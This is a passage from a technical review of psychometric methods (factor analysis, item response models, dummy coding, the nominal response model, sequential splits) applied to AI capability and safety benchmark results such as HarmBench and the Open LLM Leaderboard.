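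Two other criteria, AIC and BIC, compare candidate models. AIC is 2d − 2 ln L, where d is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data, and lower values are better. BIC replaces 2d with d ln N, where N is the number of AI systems. With 134 systems, ln N is 4.9, so BIC penalizes each parameter about two and a half times as heavily as AIC.

Finally, an analyst can hide some of the results, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. A common measure is log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual outcome. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. A log-loss of 0.26 means that the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 77%. This method has no null hypothesis, and an extra factor improves the predictions whenever it captures a pattern that recurs in the hidden results. The pattern may reflect an ability,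 or two versions of the same base system failing the same items.

### One benchmark of harmful requests

Stewart and colleagues used all three approaches to test whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. For the predictions, they hid a fifth of the 81-by-398 response matrix and repeated this with five different splits. They compared one-factor models with exploratory models and with models whose factors they had named in advance, mainly one with factors for direct, embedded and copyright requests.

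The table shows the main results. The last column is AIC minus twice the number of parameters, which equals −2 ln L and measures how poorly a model fits the results that were not hidden.

| Model | Held-out log-loss | Training misfit |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, equal slopes | 0.330 | 16,200 |
| One factor, free slopes | 0.470 | 24,052 |
| One factor, free slopes and a floor | 0.322 | 15,050 |
| Two exploratory factors | 0.287 | 12,604 |
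| Three exploratory factors | 0.284 | 12,520 |
| Ten exploratory factors | 0.284 | 12,760 |
| Three named factors, equal slopes | 0.263 | 12,599 |
| Three named factors, free slopes | 0.258 | 11,629 |
| Seven harm domains, free slopes | 0.255 | 11,235 |

The algorithm must have stopped far from the best solution when fitting the one-factor model with free slopes. This model includes the equal-slopes model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, yet its misfit is about 50% larger. Overfitting can't be the reason, because it improves the fit to the training data.

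The exploratory models have a milder form of the same problem. The model with three named factors is a restricted version of the three-factor exploratory model, so the exploratory model should fit at least as well, but it fits worse. Log-loss is nearly constant from two to ten factors, and ten factors fit no better than two. This is weak evidence about the number of factors, because the algorithm apparently made little use of the extra ones.

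The failed fit also exaggerates the benefit of a floor. Adding a floor to the one-factor model with free slopes lowered AIC by about 8,200. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made the same change for HarmBench, with other AI systems and a different estimator, AIC fell by only 60.

Stewart and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, because it doesn't depend on the failed fit. With equal slopes, using three factors instead of one reduces the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. Compared with the best one-factor model, a three-factor model reduces the log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258 and raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 72% to 77%. Stewart and colleagues also found that, on each split, every run of this three-factor model beat every run of the best one-factor model, whatever the random start.

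Their eigenvalue check is much less convincing. They simulated independent items with HarmBench's pass rates to set a cut-off, and several eigenvalues of the real data were above it. They took this as evidence against a single factor, but one factor could produce the same result if the items differ in difficulty. The prediction test avoids this objection because every model in it estimates a difficulty for each item.

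Much of the separation comes from the copyright items. The factors for direct and embedded requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright factor correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether an AI system reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training. A system that never memorized the text can pass such an item without refusing.

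Comparing one factor with two after removing the copyright items tests whether another factor remains. Two factors predicted better in all five splits, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293 for one. This difference is small, equivalent to giving the observed outcome a typical probability of 76% instead of 75%. The one-factor model also had free slopes and no floor, like the one that failed on the full data. If its fit fell even slightly short again, that could account for part of the difference. A comparison with equal slopes would be more convincing. The results therefore strongly support a separate copyright factor, but only tentatively support separating direct from embedded requests.

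The number of factors also affects comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues tested for differential item functioning, in which systems of equal ability have different chances of passing an item depending on their group. Thirteen items showed a significant difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems when they were matched on overall refusal ability, but only one did when they were matched on ability for the relevant type of request. Some of the apparent differences between developers may therefore come from combining several tendencies into one score. However, Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that abilities estimated from a narrower set of items can also absorb real differences between developers. Poor ability estimates could also have produced some of the 13 differences if the matching relied on the failed one-factor fit.

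### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors shared by eight safety benchmarks. They first fitted a one-factor model to each benchmark, which gave each AI system eight ability estimates. Then they ran an ordinary factor analysis on the estimates for 134 systems and allowed the factors to correlate.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The CFI rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis also supported three factors when it matched the extraction method, but only two when it was based on principal components. The RMSEA stayed above 0.06 for every number of factors tested. The paper treats at least two factors as the robust conclusion and uses the third to describe additional structure.

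They named the three factors after the benchmarks that load on them:

- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, all sets of harmful requests, load on one end of this factor. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, loads on the other.
- **Truthfulness:** This factor combines TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers, with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. It is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness.
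- **Contextual harm:** This factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health-related requests. It correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The name "truthfulness" is hard to reconcile with Do-Not-Answer, which is supposed to measure refusals. The third factor may reflect how the answers were scored rather than the requests themselves. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, where a program searches the answer for set phrases. A system that refuses in unusual words could do badly on both, however it handles contextual harm. Re-scoring the two benchmarks with a language-model judge would show which explanation is right.

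Eight benchmarks are also very few for three factors. They have only 28 correlations among them, and a three-factor model has 21 free parameters to reproduce them. A CFI of 0.97 is therefore less impressive than it would be with dozens of benchmarks.

The two-stage design assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. The HarmBench results give some reason to doubt this, and if the assumption is wrong, a benchmark's ability estimate is a blend whose correlations are hard to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore also fitted models with one to four factors to all 5,055 items at once, with no restriction on which items load on which factor. They estimated the item parameters from four fifths of the AI systems and calculated the likelihood of all the results of the remaining fifth. Dividing by the number of results gives a log-loss per response:

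| Factors | Held-out log-loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 552,807 | 582,104 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 526,926 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 514,439 | 573,025 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 509,751 | 582,976 |

A single factor is clearly too few, and adding a second brings the largest improvement. The criteria give different results on whether to add more. BIC is lowest with two factors because a third adds about 5,000 slopes, one for nearly every item. AIC and the held-out results were still improving at four factors, the largest number tested. Parallel analysis of the items gave an upper limit of 22 components, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that this method overcounts when there are far fewer systems than items.

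Holding out whole AI systems is a stricter test than holding out single results, because the model must predict results for systems that were not used to fit it. But related systems can still be on both sides of the split. Of the 192 systems in the study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so some of the gain from a third or fourth factor may come from patterns shared within a family.

The item-level fit does confirm that AI systems that refuse more harmful requests tend to answer fewer harmless ones. Even with a single factor, the average loading was 0.92 for HarmBench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore partly cancel each other out in an unweighted average of safety scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 randomly chosen items reproduced the ranking of AI systems on the average of all eight benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.65, rising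 to 0.82 when they reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

Researchers studying capability benchmarks mostly debate how much a general factor explains and how much narrower factors add. Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks have about 20,700 items in total. Since no software could fit all the items at once, they drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the sampled items, and repeated this 400 times.

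As a control, they also shuffled the items between benchmarks at random in each round and refitted the models. A structure that describes real differences between benchmarks should then fit much worse, while one that fits well only because it is flexible should fit almost as well as before.

| Structure | CFI | CFI, items shuffled | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.95 |
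| One general factor | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.059 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.054 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.043 | 0.77 |

The AUC measures held-out prediction as the chance that a model gives a higher pass probability to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen failure.

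The results rule out a model with only uncorrelated benchmark factors, which Hardy and colleagues see as the assumption behind reporting each benchmark as a separate skill. They prefer the bifactor model, which adds a general factor to uncorrelated benchmark factors. It fits better than the four simpler structures and has one of the two highest AUCs. A bifactor model with correlated benchmark factors fits better still, but it predicts held-out data poorly, so they treat it as a check on flexibility.

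The AUC is a questionable basis for that choice. It is just as high for uncorrelated benchmark factors, which fit by far the worst, so a high AUC is little evidence that a factor model gets the relations between benchmarks right. Allowing the benchmark factors to correlate lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, but this isn't good evidence that the abilities are uncorrelated. The model with correlated factors includes the uncorrelated one as a special case and fits the correlations far better, so the drop may come from the way the factor scores were estimated.

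The bifactor model improves on the one-factor model's CFI by 0.083. When items are shuffled into random groups, an improvement of 0.037 remains, so by this measure almost half of the improvement has nothing to do with the benchmarks. This limits how the benchmark factors can be interpreted. The RMSEA, which takes the number of parameters into account, gives more support to the benchmark factors, since shuffling removes nearly all of the bifactor model's advantage on it. For the correlated bifactor model, 87% of the gain in CFI remains after shuffling.

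A bifactor model also has a built-in advantage over the structure in which benchmark factors depend on a general factor. That structure is a special case of the bifactor model in which the ratio between an item's general and specific loadings is the same for all items in a benchmark. The bifactor model's better fit shows that this ratio varies, which is unsurprising for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of items, but it doesn't show that the general factor affects the items directly. As Hardy and colleagues note, bifactor models in research on people tend to produce general factors too readily and to absorb other kinds of dependence between items, and nobody has studied whether they do so with AI systems.

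None of the six structures accounts for all the dependence between items. Hardy and colleagues estimated how much two items would still correlate once the factors were removed, and averaged the results over many samples. All six structures underestimated the relations between items from different benchmarks overall. The most significant overestimate was for pairs with one item from MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories, and one from IFEval, which tests whether a system follows precise instructions.

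Such residual correlations violate local independence, and a skill that the items share can cause them. Suppose that some AI systems are better than others at producing answers in the required format, and that this skill has a loading of 0.3 on two items that otherwise measure different abilities. The propensities for the two items then correlate 0.09 more than those abilities imply. If the same skill affects hundreds of items across several benchmarks, it can be mistaken for part of the general factor.

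### Analyses of whole-benchmark scores

Most earlier studies used one score per task, which simplifies the analysis but hides any mixture of abilities within a task. According to Kearns's summary, the two early studies found different numbers of factors, but both found that nearly all tasks correlate positively. Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 34 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Their model fitted poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which they expected because they had fewer AI systems than tasks.

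Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 AI systems, leaving 591. After their factor model based on human abilities failed, they settled on a model with two factors. One factor combined reading and writing with specialized knowledge. They called the other "Artificial General Ability". Every task loaded heavily on it, with an average loading of 0.81, and it accounted for 66% of the variance.

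Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found many more factors. They tested 60 AI systems on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, with names such as "Domain QA" and "Long-document comprehension". They chose the number by keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 and requiring them to explain 85% of the variance. Neither rule distinguishes real factors from chance correlations. With 60 systems and 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would be above 1. Real tasks share a lot of variance, which leaves less for the remaining eigenvalues, but an eigenvalue above 1 is still weak evidence of a real factor in a sample of this size.

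At least one of the eight factors, "Social and ethical judgment", looks weak. Its largest loading is 0.38, so it explains no more than 14% of the variance in any task. The other tasks that load strongly on it are a mixed group, including the general knowledge test MMLU and a news summarization task, which loads negatively.

Maimon and colleagues support their choice of eight factors with stability tests. When they removed a random 30% of the AI systems, all eight factors reappeared with only small rotations. With six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared, while a ninth and tenth seemed redundant. These tests show that the solution doesn't depend on a few systems or tasks. But a stable factor could still be an artifact. For example, it could reflect a habit of one large family of systems, because most of that family remains in each subsample.

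Maimon and colleagues also compared their factor scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For the 13 systems in both data sets, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86. They argue that it was higher because of a few tasks that resemble Arena conversations. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to prefer the factor scores for predicting people's overall preferences.

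Kearns argues that studies of this kind mistake the size of AI systems for an ability. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities" model, which extends ordinary factor analysis by letting the factors depend on the logarithm of a system's parameter count and by transforming the scores so that their relation to ability is a curve with a floor for guessing. The data are scores on 19 difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

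An ordinary linear analysis found a dominant factor with 72% of the tasks' shared variance, followed by one with 16%. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the model removes a dominant factor that was a proxy for size. But Kearns also fitted a model with the curved transformation and without size, and its shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, so nearly all of the change came from the curve. This resembles the false factors that appear when a linear model is fitted to curved data, except that here the linear model produced one overly broad factor instead of an extra one.

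Shares like these also depend on where the analyst places the axes, so a dominant factor may disappear from the table while the correlations stay high. The first eigenvalue doesn't depend on that choice. In the untransformed data it was 11.7, or 62% of the total variance. A strong common dimension remained after Kearns removed the part of each score that was predictable from size, with a first eigenvalue of 9.3, or 49%.

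Kearns also tested whether the new factors predict a task left out of the analysis better than principal components do. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new factors and 1.47 with principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods did much better than parameter count alone, which had an error of 3.56, so the scores contain a good deal of information beyond model size.

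### What the general factor means

On capability benchmarks, AI systems that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, but researchers disagree about the cause. The average correlation was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data, 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's and 0.64 in Kearns's.

Scale partly explains why benchmark scores correlate. Model size explained about half of the variance in the broadest of Burnell and colleagues' factors, a quarter in Ilić and Gignac's general factor and 47% in Kearns's dominant one. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor. The rise was 0.52 for the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and close to zero for the other five benchmark factors. But controlling for size only lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count is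 also a crude measure of scale, since developers can train a small model on far more data than a large one.

The general factor can reflect both scale and ability, though. If larger systems are better at reasoning in general, the factor will correlate with size because size is one of its causes. Kearns's objection applies only if the factor contains nothing beyond size, and the correlations that remain suggest that it contains something more.

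Release date could produce a general factor without any general ability. Suppose that skill in mathematics and skill in law are unrelated among the systems released in any one year, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 within that year. If developers raise the average of both skills by 1 each year, the two skills will correlate at 0.56 across four years of releases, the same as the average correlation in Burnell and colleagues' data. An analyst could check this by looking only at systems of similar size released within a few months of each other. If the general factor mostly disappeared, progress over time would be the likelier explanation.

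The general factor may also arise because some developers are better at everything. A company with more money, cleaner data and better engineers can improve its systems in many areas at once, even if each area needs separate work. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a system accounted for about 9% of the variance in leaderboard scores, compared with 4% for its architecture. The submitter's share also includes differences in documentation and availability, so it only roughly indicates developers' skill. If so, the general factor describes how companies build AI systems and could weaken if more of them specialized.

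Some evidence suggests that developers can raise one skill without raising the others. In Hardy and colleagues' model, systems that use a chat template, which usually means they were trained on instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR and 0.22 lower on the general factor. Hardy and colleagues caution that these are differences between existing systems and may have other causes. Still, they are hard to explain if a single ability determines every score.

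Overlap between the skills that different tests use is enough to create a general factor, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each benchmark draws equally on a random 60 of them, any two benchmarks share 36 skills on average and their scores correlate at about 0.6. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, even though no single ability causes it.

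The safety benchmarks show that a general factor does not always appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated eight abilities whose average correlation was only 0.10, and AHB and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56. Developers want their systems to be good at both mathematics and law, but they have to choose between refusing more and answering more, and they make different choices. This fits the idea that positive correlations partly reflect what developers are trying to improve.

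The cause of the general factor hardly matters for predicting how a similar system will do on a similar benchmark. It does matter for a new kind of system, such as one trained almost entirely on program code. If coding draws on a general ability, that system should also do well on law questions, even though it had little chance to learn law. It should not if the general factor comes from developers improving everything at once. We can't tell which explanation is right from correlations among existing systems, because few of them differ in just one respect. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical systems on different subjects and measure how far the gains spread to other subjects.

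## Unordered outcomes and dummy coding

Suppose that every item on a benchmark ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. These outcomes have no agreed order, so a set of thresholds doesn't fit them, and a pass/fail code merges two of them. Analysts who want to keep all three often use dummy coding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column:

| Outcome | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
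|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Factor analysis software treats these columns as three separate pass/fail items. Because they all come from one event, the analysis finds relations between them that the coding created.

### Correlations that come from the coding

An AI system whose answer is wrong hasn't also refused, so the dummies of one item correlate negatively whatever the item measures. If shares p₁ and p₂ of the systems fall into two categories, the product of the two dummies is always 0 and their covariance is −p₁p₂. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation:

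r = −√( p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) )

For three equally likely categories, the correlation between any two dummy variables is −0.5. If 60% of systems are correct, 30% wrong and 10% refuse, the correlation is −0.80 between correct and wrong, −0.41 between correct and refused, and −0.22 between wrong and refused.

Ability doesn't appear in this formula, so the correlations would be the same if each system's outcome were chosen at random. A factor analysis still has to account for them. One factor can't produce three negative correlations, because two of the three loadings must have the same sign. Two factors can reproduce correlations of −0.5, but only by explaining all the variance of all three dummies, even when the item is pure noise.

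Twenty such items have 60 dummies. Even with an unlimited number of AI systems, 40 of the eigenvalues are 1.5 and the other 20 are zero, so the rule that keeps eigenvalues above 1 wrongly gives 40 factors. Parallel analysis also gives 40 factors in a large sample if it simulates 60 unrelated columns, because its cut-offs approach 1. To avoid this, it has to simulate 20 three-way outcomes and dummy-code them.

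On a real benchmark, a strong ability shared by many items would still produce the largest eigenvalue. But a correlation of −0.80 within an item is stronger than most correlations between items, so one of the smaller factors in an exploratory analysis may represent only the categories of a single item.

Tetrachoric correlations make the problem worse. No system can be in two categories of the same item, so one cell of the two-by-two table is always empty, and the estimate goes to −1. Testing more systems may fill an empty cell for two pass/fail items, but it can't fill this one. Three propensities also can't all correlate at −1, because if the first is the opposite of the second and the second is the opposite of the third, the first and third are identical. The correlation matrix for a three-category item has eigenvalues of 2, 2 and −1, so it isn't positive-definite.

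### Outcomes that cannot happen

Suppose an AI system of a given ability has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a 40% chance of answering wrongly and a 10% chance of refusing. An item factor model for the three dummies assumes local independence, so it multiplies their probabilities. It therefore gives "both correct and wrong" a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability that exactly one dummy equals 1 is only 0.48, so the model assigns more than half of its probability to results that cannot occur.

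Adding factors cannot fix this, because local independence must hold among systems with the same factor scores, and the dummies are mutually exclusive even among those systems.

The model also counts the same evidence more than once. With three equally likely categories, the dummies appear to contain 1.5 times as much Fisher information about ability as the outcome does, which makes standard errors 18% too small. Coding a pass/fail item as two dummies doubles the apparent information, because the second column is the first with 0 and 1 swapped.

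### Dropping a category

The textbook advice in regression is to leave out the dummy for one category, which becomes the reference. This removes the exact dependence among the columns, which otherwise always add up to 1. For a pass/fail item, this solves the whole problem because only the usual 0/1 column is left.

With three categories, dropping one dummy leaves two that still exclude each other. If the categories are equally likely, their correlation is still −0.5. Their tetrachoric correlation is still −1, and the model still assigns a probability of 0.2 to both being 1. Twenty items of pure noise now produce 20 rather than 40 eigenvalues of 1.5. Dropping a dummy works in regression because the dummies are predictors, and a regression doesn't model the correlations among predictors. In factor analysis the dummies are outcomes, so the model has to account for their correlations.

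The result also depends on which category the analyst drops. With 60% correct answers, 30% wrong answers and 10% refusals, the two remaining dummies correlate at −0.80 if the analyst drops refusals and at −0.22 if the analyst drops correct answers. In a linear analysis, the analyst can allow the residuals of dummies from the same item to correlate. This absorbs much of the artifact, but only approximately, because the correlation produced by mutual exclusion changes with ability as the categories become more or less likely.

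Dummy coding discards any order the categories have. The dummies for grades 4 and 5 on a rubric correlate negatively, although both grades indicate a strong system. Economists met this problem when they built wealth indices from household surveys by running principal component analysis on dummies, a procedure Filmer and Pritchett popularized in 2001. Kolenikov and Angeles (2009), in *Socioeconomic Status Measurement with Discrete Proxy Variables*, compared this procedure with alternatives in a large simulation. Keeping each ordered variable as a single column worked better than dummies, and so did polychoric correlations. These results favor keeping an existing order, but they don't justify assigning a rank to refusals.

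### The nominal response model

In 1972, R. Darrell Bock published a model that treats the categories of an item as one choice. Each category k has a slope aₖ and an intercept cₖ:

P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σₘ exp(aₘθ + cₘ)

The denominator sums over all the item's categories, so their probabilities add up to 1 and a response cannot fall into two categories. With two categories, the model reduces to the logistic pass/fail curve.

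The data determine only the differences between slopes. Adding 1 to every slope multiplies every numerator and the denominator by exp(θ), so the probabilities stay the same. The same holds for intercepts. Analysts therefore need a convention, such as making the slopes sum to zero or setting the slope of one reference category to zero. Choosing a reference category, unlike dropping a dummy, does not affect the predicted probabilities.

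The choice of coding does change the slope values. Slopes of 0 for wrong, 0.5 for refused and 1.5 for correct describe the same item as slopes of −0.67, −0.17 and 0.83. The refusal slope is positive in the first version and negative in the second, so it means nothing on its own, and neither sign shows whether stronger systems refuse more. A category becomes more likely as ability rises only where its slope is above the average slope, weighted by the category probabilities at that ability. If all the intercepts are zero, refusals on this item rise from 26% at θ = −2 to a peak of 35% just below average ability, then fall to 11% at θ = 2.

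#### How much pass/fail scoring loses

The slopes also act as scores. Once the item parameters are known, a system's ability estimate depends only on the sum of the slopes of its outcomes. In the example, a refusal counts a third as much as a correct answer. Counting refusals as wrong assumes that refusals and wrong answers have equal slopes, and an analyst can test this assumption against the data.

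When the slopes differ, merging the categories loses information. *Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) gives a general formula for this loss, which is the probability of the merged category times the variance of the slopes within it. For the example item, merging loses 43% of the information at θ = −2, 11% at θ = 0 and 4% at θ = 2. The loss is small at high θ because strong systems rarely fail, so distinguishing between their failures adds little information.

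Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, found this pattern when he applied the model to the answers a large sample of people gave to 20 vocabulary items. Scoring every option was substantially more precise than pass/fail scoring for people below the median, and about equally precise for those above it.

#### Several factors

In the multidimensional version, each category has a slope on every factor:

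P(k) ∝ exp(aₖ · θ + cₖ)

The dot product adds up slope times factor score over the factors. Suppose that one factor is knowledge and the other caution. Wrong answers have slopes of 0 on both, correct answers have a slope of 1.5 on knowledge, refusals have a slope of 1.5 on caution, and everything else is 0. Two AI systems then have these chances:

| AI system | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
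| Cautious (knowledge 1, caution 1) | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Bold (knowledge 0, caution −1) | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Pass/fail scoring can't tell these systems apart, although one of them knows more and the other is wrong more than four times as often.

The example makes the strong assumption that the ratio of correct to wrong answers depends only on knowledge, so a system that becomes more cautious loses the same proportion of its correct and wrong answers. A system that refuses mainly when it lacks the knowledge to answer would lose a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones. The model can represent this if correct answers have a higher slope on caution than wrong answers.

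A single category may also mix different behaviors, such as refusals from ignorance and refusals from caution. Lee and Jo model this by giving each category several hidden reasons, each with its own slope and intercept, and summing their exponentials. They warn that the responses only partially identify each reason, and the analyst has to choose how many to include. Recording the reason would be better, for instance by having a judge label policy refusals separately from "I don't know".

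#### Ordered models as special cases

Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, describes the nominal model as a background model from which analysts can derive several ordered ones. If the slopes are 0, 1 and 2 for every item, each step up the scale follows a logistic curve:

log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δₖ

This is the partial credit model, where δₖ is the difficulty of step k. If the categories are wrong, refused and correct, in that order, a refusal earns exactly half the credit of a correct answer. Letting the slopes vary tests that assumption, and their order is then estimated from the data. The graded response model isn't a special case of the model with varying slopes, because it models the probability of reaching each category or higher instead of comparing single categories.

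### Splitting the outcome in sequence

Analysts can also keep using pass/fail software if they divide the outcome into two questions. Was the answer correct? If not, did the system refuse or give a wrong answer? The second question doesn't arise after a correct answer, so its entry is missing:

| Outcome | Correct? | Refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | missing |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
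| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

This differs from dummy coding with "wrong" as the reference category in one cell. The dummy for refusals is 0 after a correct answer, and here the entry is missing. That one change removes the false evidence. If π is the chance of a correct answer and q the chance that a failure is a refusal, the three outcomes have these probabilities:

- Correct: π
- Refused: (1 − π)q
- Wrong: (1 − π)(1 − q)

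The three probabilities add up to 1, and each is a product of ordinary pass/fail probabilities. The likelihood therefore factorizes, and software can treat the two splits as separate, locally independent items. In the earlier example, π is 0.5 and q is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which reproduces the probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%.

The analysis must include both splits and use each system's whole row, as marginal maximum likelihood does. Whether the second entry is missing then depends only on the first, which is observed. Methods that start from pairwise correlations don't use the whole row, so they would relate an item's second split to other items using only the systems that failed that item, which tend to be weaker. They also can't estimate a correlation between an item's two splits, since the first is always 0 when the second is present.

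#### The order of the splits

De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, apply this method to exam questions that people leave blank, but they ask first whether the person answered and then whether the answer was correct. The order determines what the factors mean. These are the probabilities for the cautious and the bold system under each possible order:

| Order of the splits | First split (cautious, bold) | Second split (cautious, bold) |
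|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, then refused or wrong | Correct: 45%, 45% | Refused: 82%, 18% |
| Answered or not, then correct or wrong | Answered: 55%, 90% | Correct: 82%, 50% |
| Wrong or not, then correct or refused | Wrong: 10%, 45% | Correct: 50%, 82% |

If the first split separates correct responses from all others, its factor is the ability that normal accuracy measures, with refusals counted as failures. If the first split separates answers from refusals, the ability factor covers only the questions that the system chose to answer, and the cautious system ranks higher. In the last row, the second split favors the bold system because that system rarely refuses. An analyst who labels the factor for "correct" as just "ability" can therefore reverse the ranking of two systems by changing the order of the splits.

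The orders are also different statistical models. Any order can describe a single set of three probabilities, but each assumes that different probabilities follow a logistic curve as θ changes. Tutz notes that the sequential model for an ordered scale changes if the analyst reverses the categories, and that each parameter describes only the choice at its own step. His example of an item with a natural order is (√49 − 9)³, where a person must find the root before subtracting 9, even though the subtraction may be easier. "Answered or not" is a suitable first split for an AI system that screens requests before trying to answer them, while "correct or not" suits a system that admits failure only after trying. When the process is unknown, analysts can compare how well each order predicts held-out results.

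De Boeck and Partchev give each split its own factor and estimate the correlation between them, which shows whether more able people leave fewer questions blank. If a single factor is enough for all the splits, the categories can be treated as ordered. If not, the trait the item measures depends on the position on the scale, and an ordered model would mix the traits. Their software can't estimate discriminations, so all items have equal slopes, but other item response software can estimate them.

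*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) addresses a similar modeling choice for examiners who could judge evidence to be of no value, call a comparison inconclusive or reach a conclusion. It favors sequential splits because they don't require an order and represent each decision explicitly. On one question, a model with ordered categories gave "no value" as the right answer, although eight examiners had correctly excluded a match.

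### Multiple correspondence analysis

Multiple correspondence analysis is a counterpart of principal component analysis for categorical data. It starts from the full set of dummies, but its weighting avoids some of the problems of ordinary dummy coding. The analyst subtracts p, the share of systems in the category, from each dummy, divides by √p, and extracts the directions with the most variance. Each system and each category gets a position along these directions.

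The weights matter when some categories are more common than others. For example, suppose an item is pure noise and its three categories have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. In an analysis of ordinary correlations, its dummies vary along two dimensions with variances of 1.83 and 1.17, so the coding alone makes one direction look more important. With the weights of multiple correspondence analysis, the two variances are equal. A large table of noise items therefore gives roughly equal eigenvalues, and only those above the average are worth interpreting.

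For pass/fail items, the method gives the same dimensions as a principal component analysis of phi correlations. It can therefore also produce difficulty factors.

#### The link to the factor model

The method has no explicit probability model, but Fithian and Josse (2016) proved in *Multiple Correspondence Analysis & the Multilogit Bilinear Model* that it is the first step towards fitting one. Their model is the multidimensional nominal response model. It treats the systems' positions as fixed unknowns, as in joint maximum likelihood. For each system, item and category, let Γ be the part of the exponent that depends on the system's position. The number of factors limits how freely the values of Γ can vary, which makes the likelihood hard to maximize directly.

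The proof starts from the assumption that all systems are alike, so every Γ is 0 and each category has its overall share p. It then approximates the log-likelihood near that point by a quadratic function. Apart from a constant, the contribution of one system on one item is:

Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)Γₖ − ½ Σₖ pₖΓₖ²

Here yₖ is the dummy for category k. The first term is larger when Γ points towards the observed outcome, and the second penalizes large values of Γ. The exact second term is half the variance of Γ over the categories, which also contains the square of Σ pₖΓₖ because the categories are mutually exclusive. Only differences between categories matter, so Fithian and Josse can require Σ pₖΓₖ to be 0, which removes the square.

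The singular value decomposition of the table with entries (yₖ − pₖ)/√pₖ solves the remaining weighted least-squares problem for any number of factors. Multiple correspondence analysis uses exactly the same calculation.

A single step is accurate only if the systems differ little, because the approximation effectively replaces exp(Γ) with 1 + Γ. For Γ = 0.2, this gives 1.20 instead of 1.22, but for Γ = 2 it gives 3 instead of 7.4. For Γ below −1, the implied probability is negative.

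Fithian and Josse checked this with simulated items that had three categories each. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated probabilities for two factors of equal strength:

| Respondents and items | Strength of the factors | Full model | Multiple correspondence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | Weak | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| 50 and 20 | Strong | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 300 and 100 | Weak | 0.005 | 0.006 |
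| 300 and 100 | Strong | 0.004 | 0.042 |

When factors are weak, multiple correspondence analysis does about as well as the full model, and better in small samples, where the full model overfits. Penalizing large parameters can make the full model more accurate than multiple correspondence analysis. In one small simulation with six weak factors, the penalty reduced the full model's error from 0.115 to 0.028, compared with 0.071 for multiple correspondence analysis.

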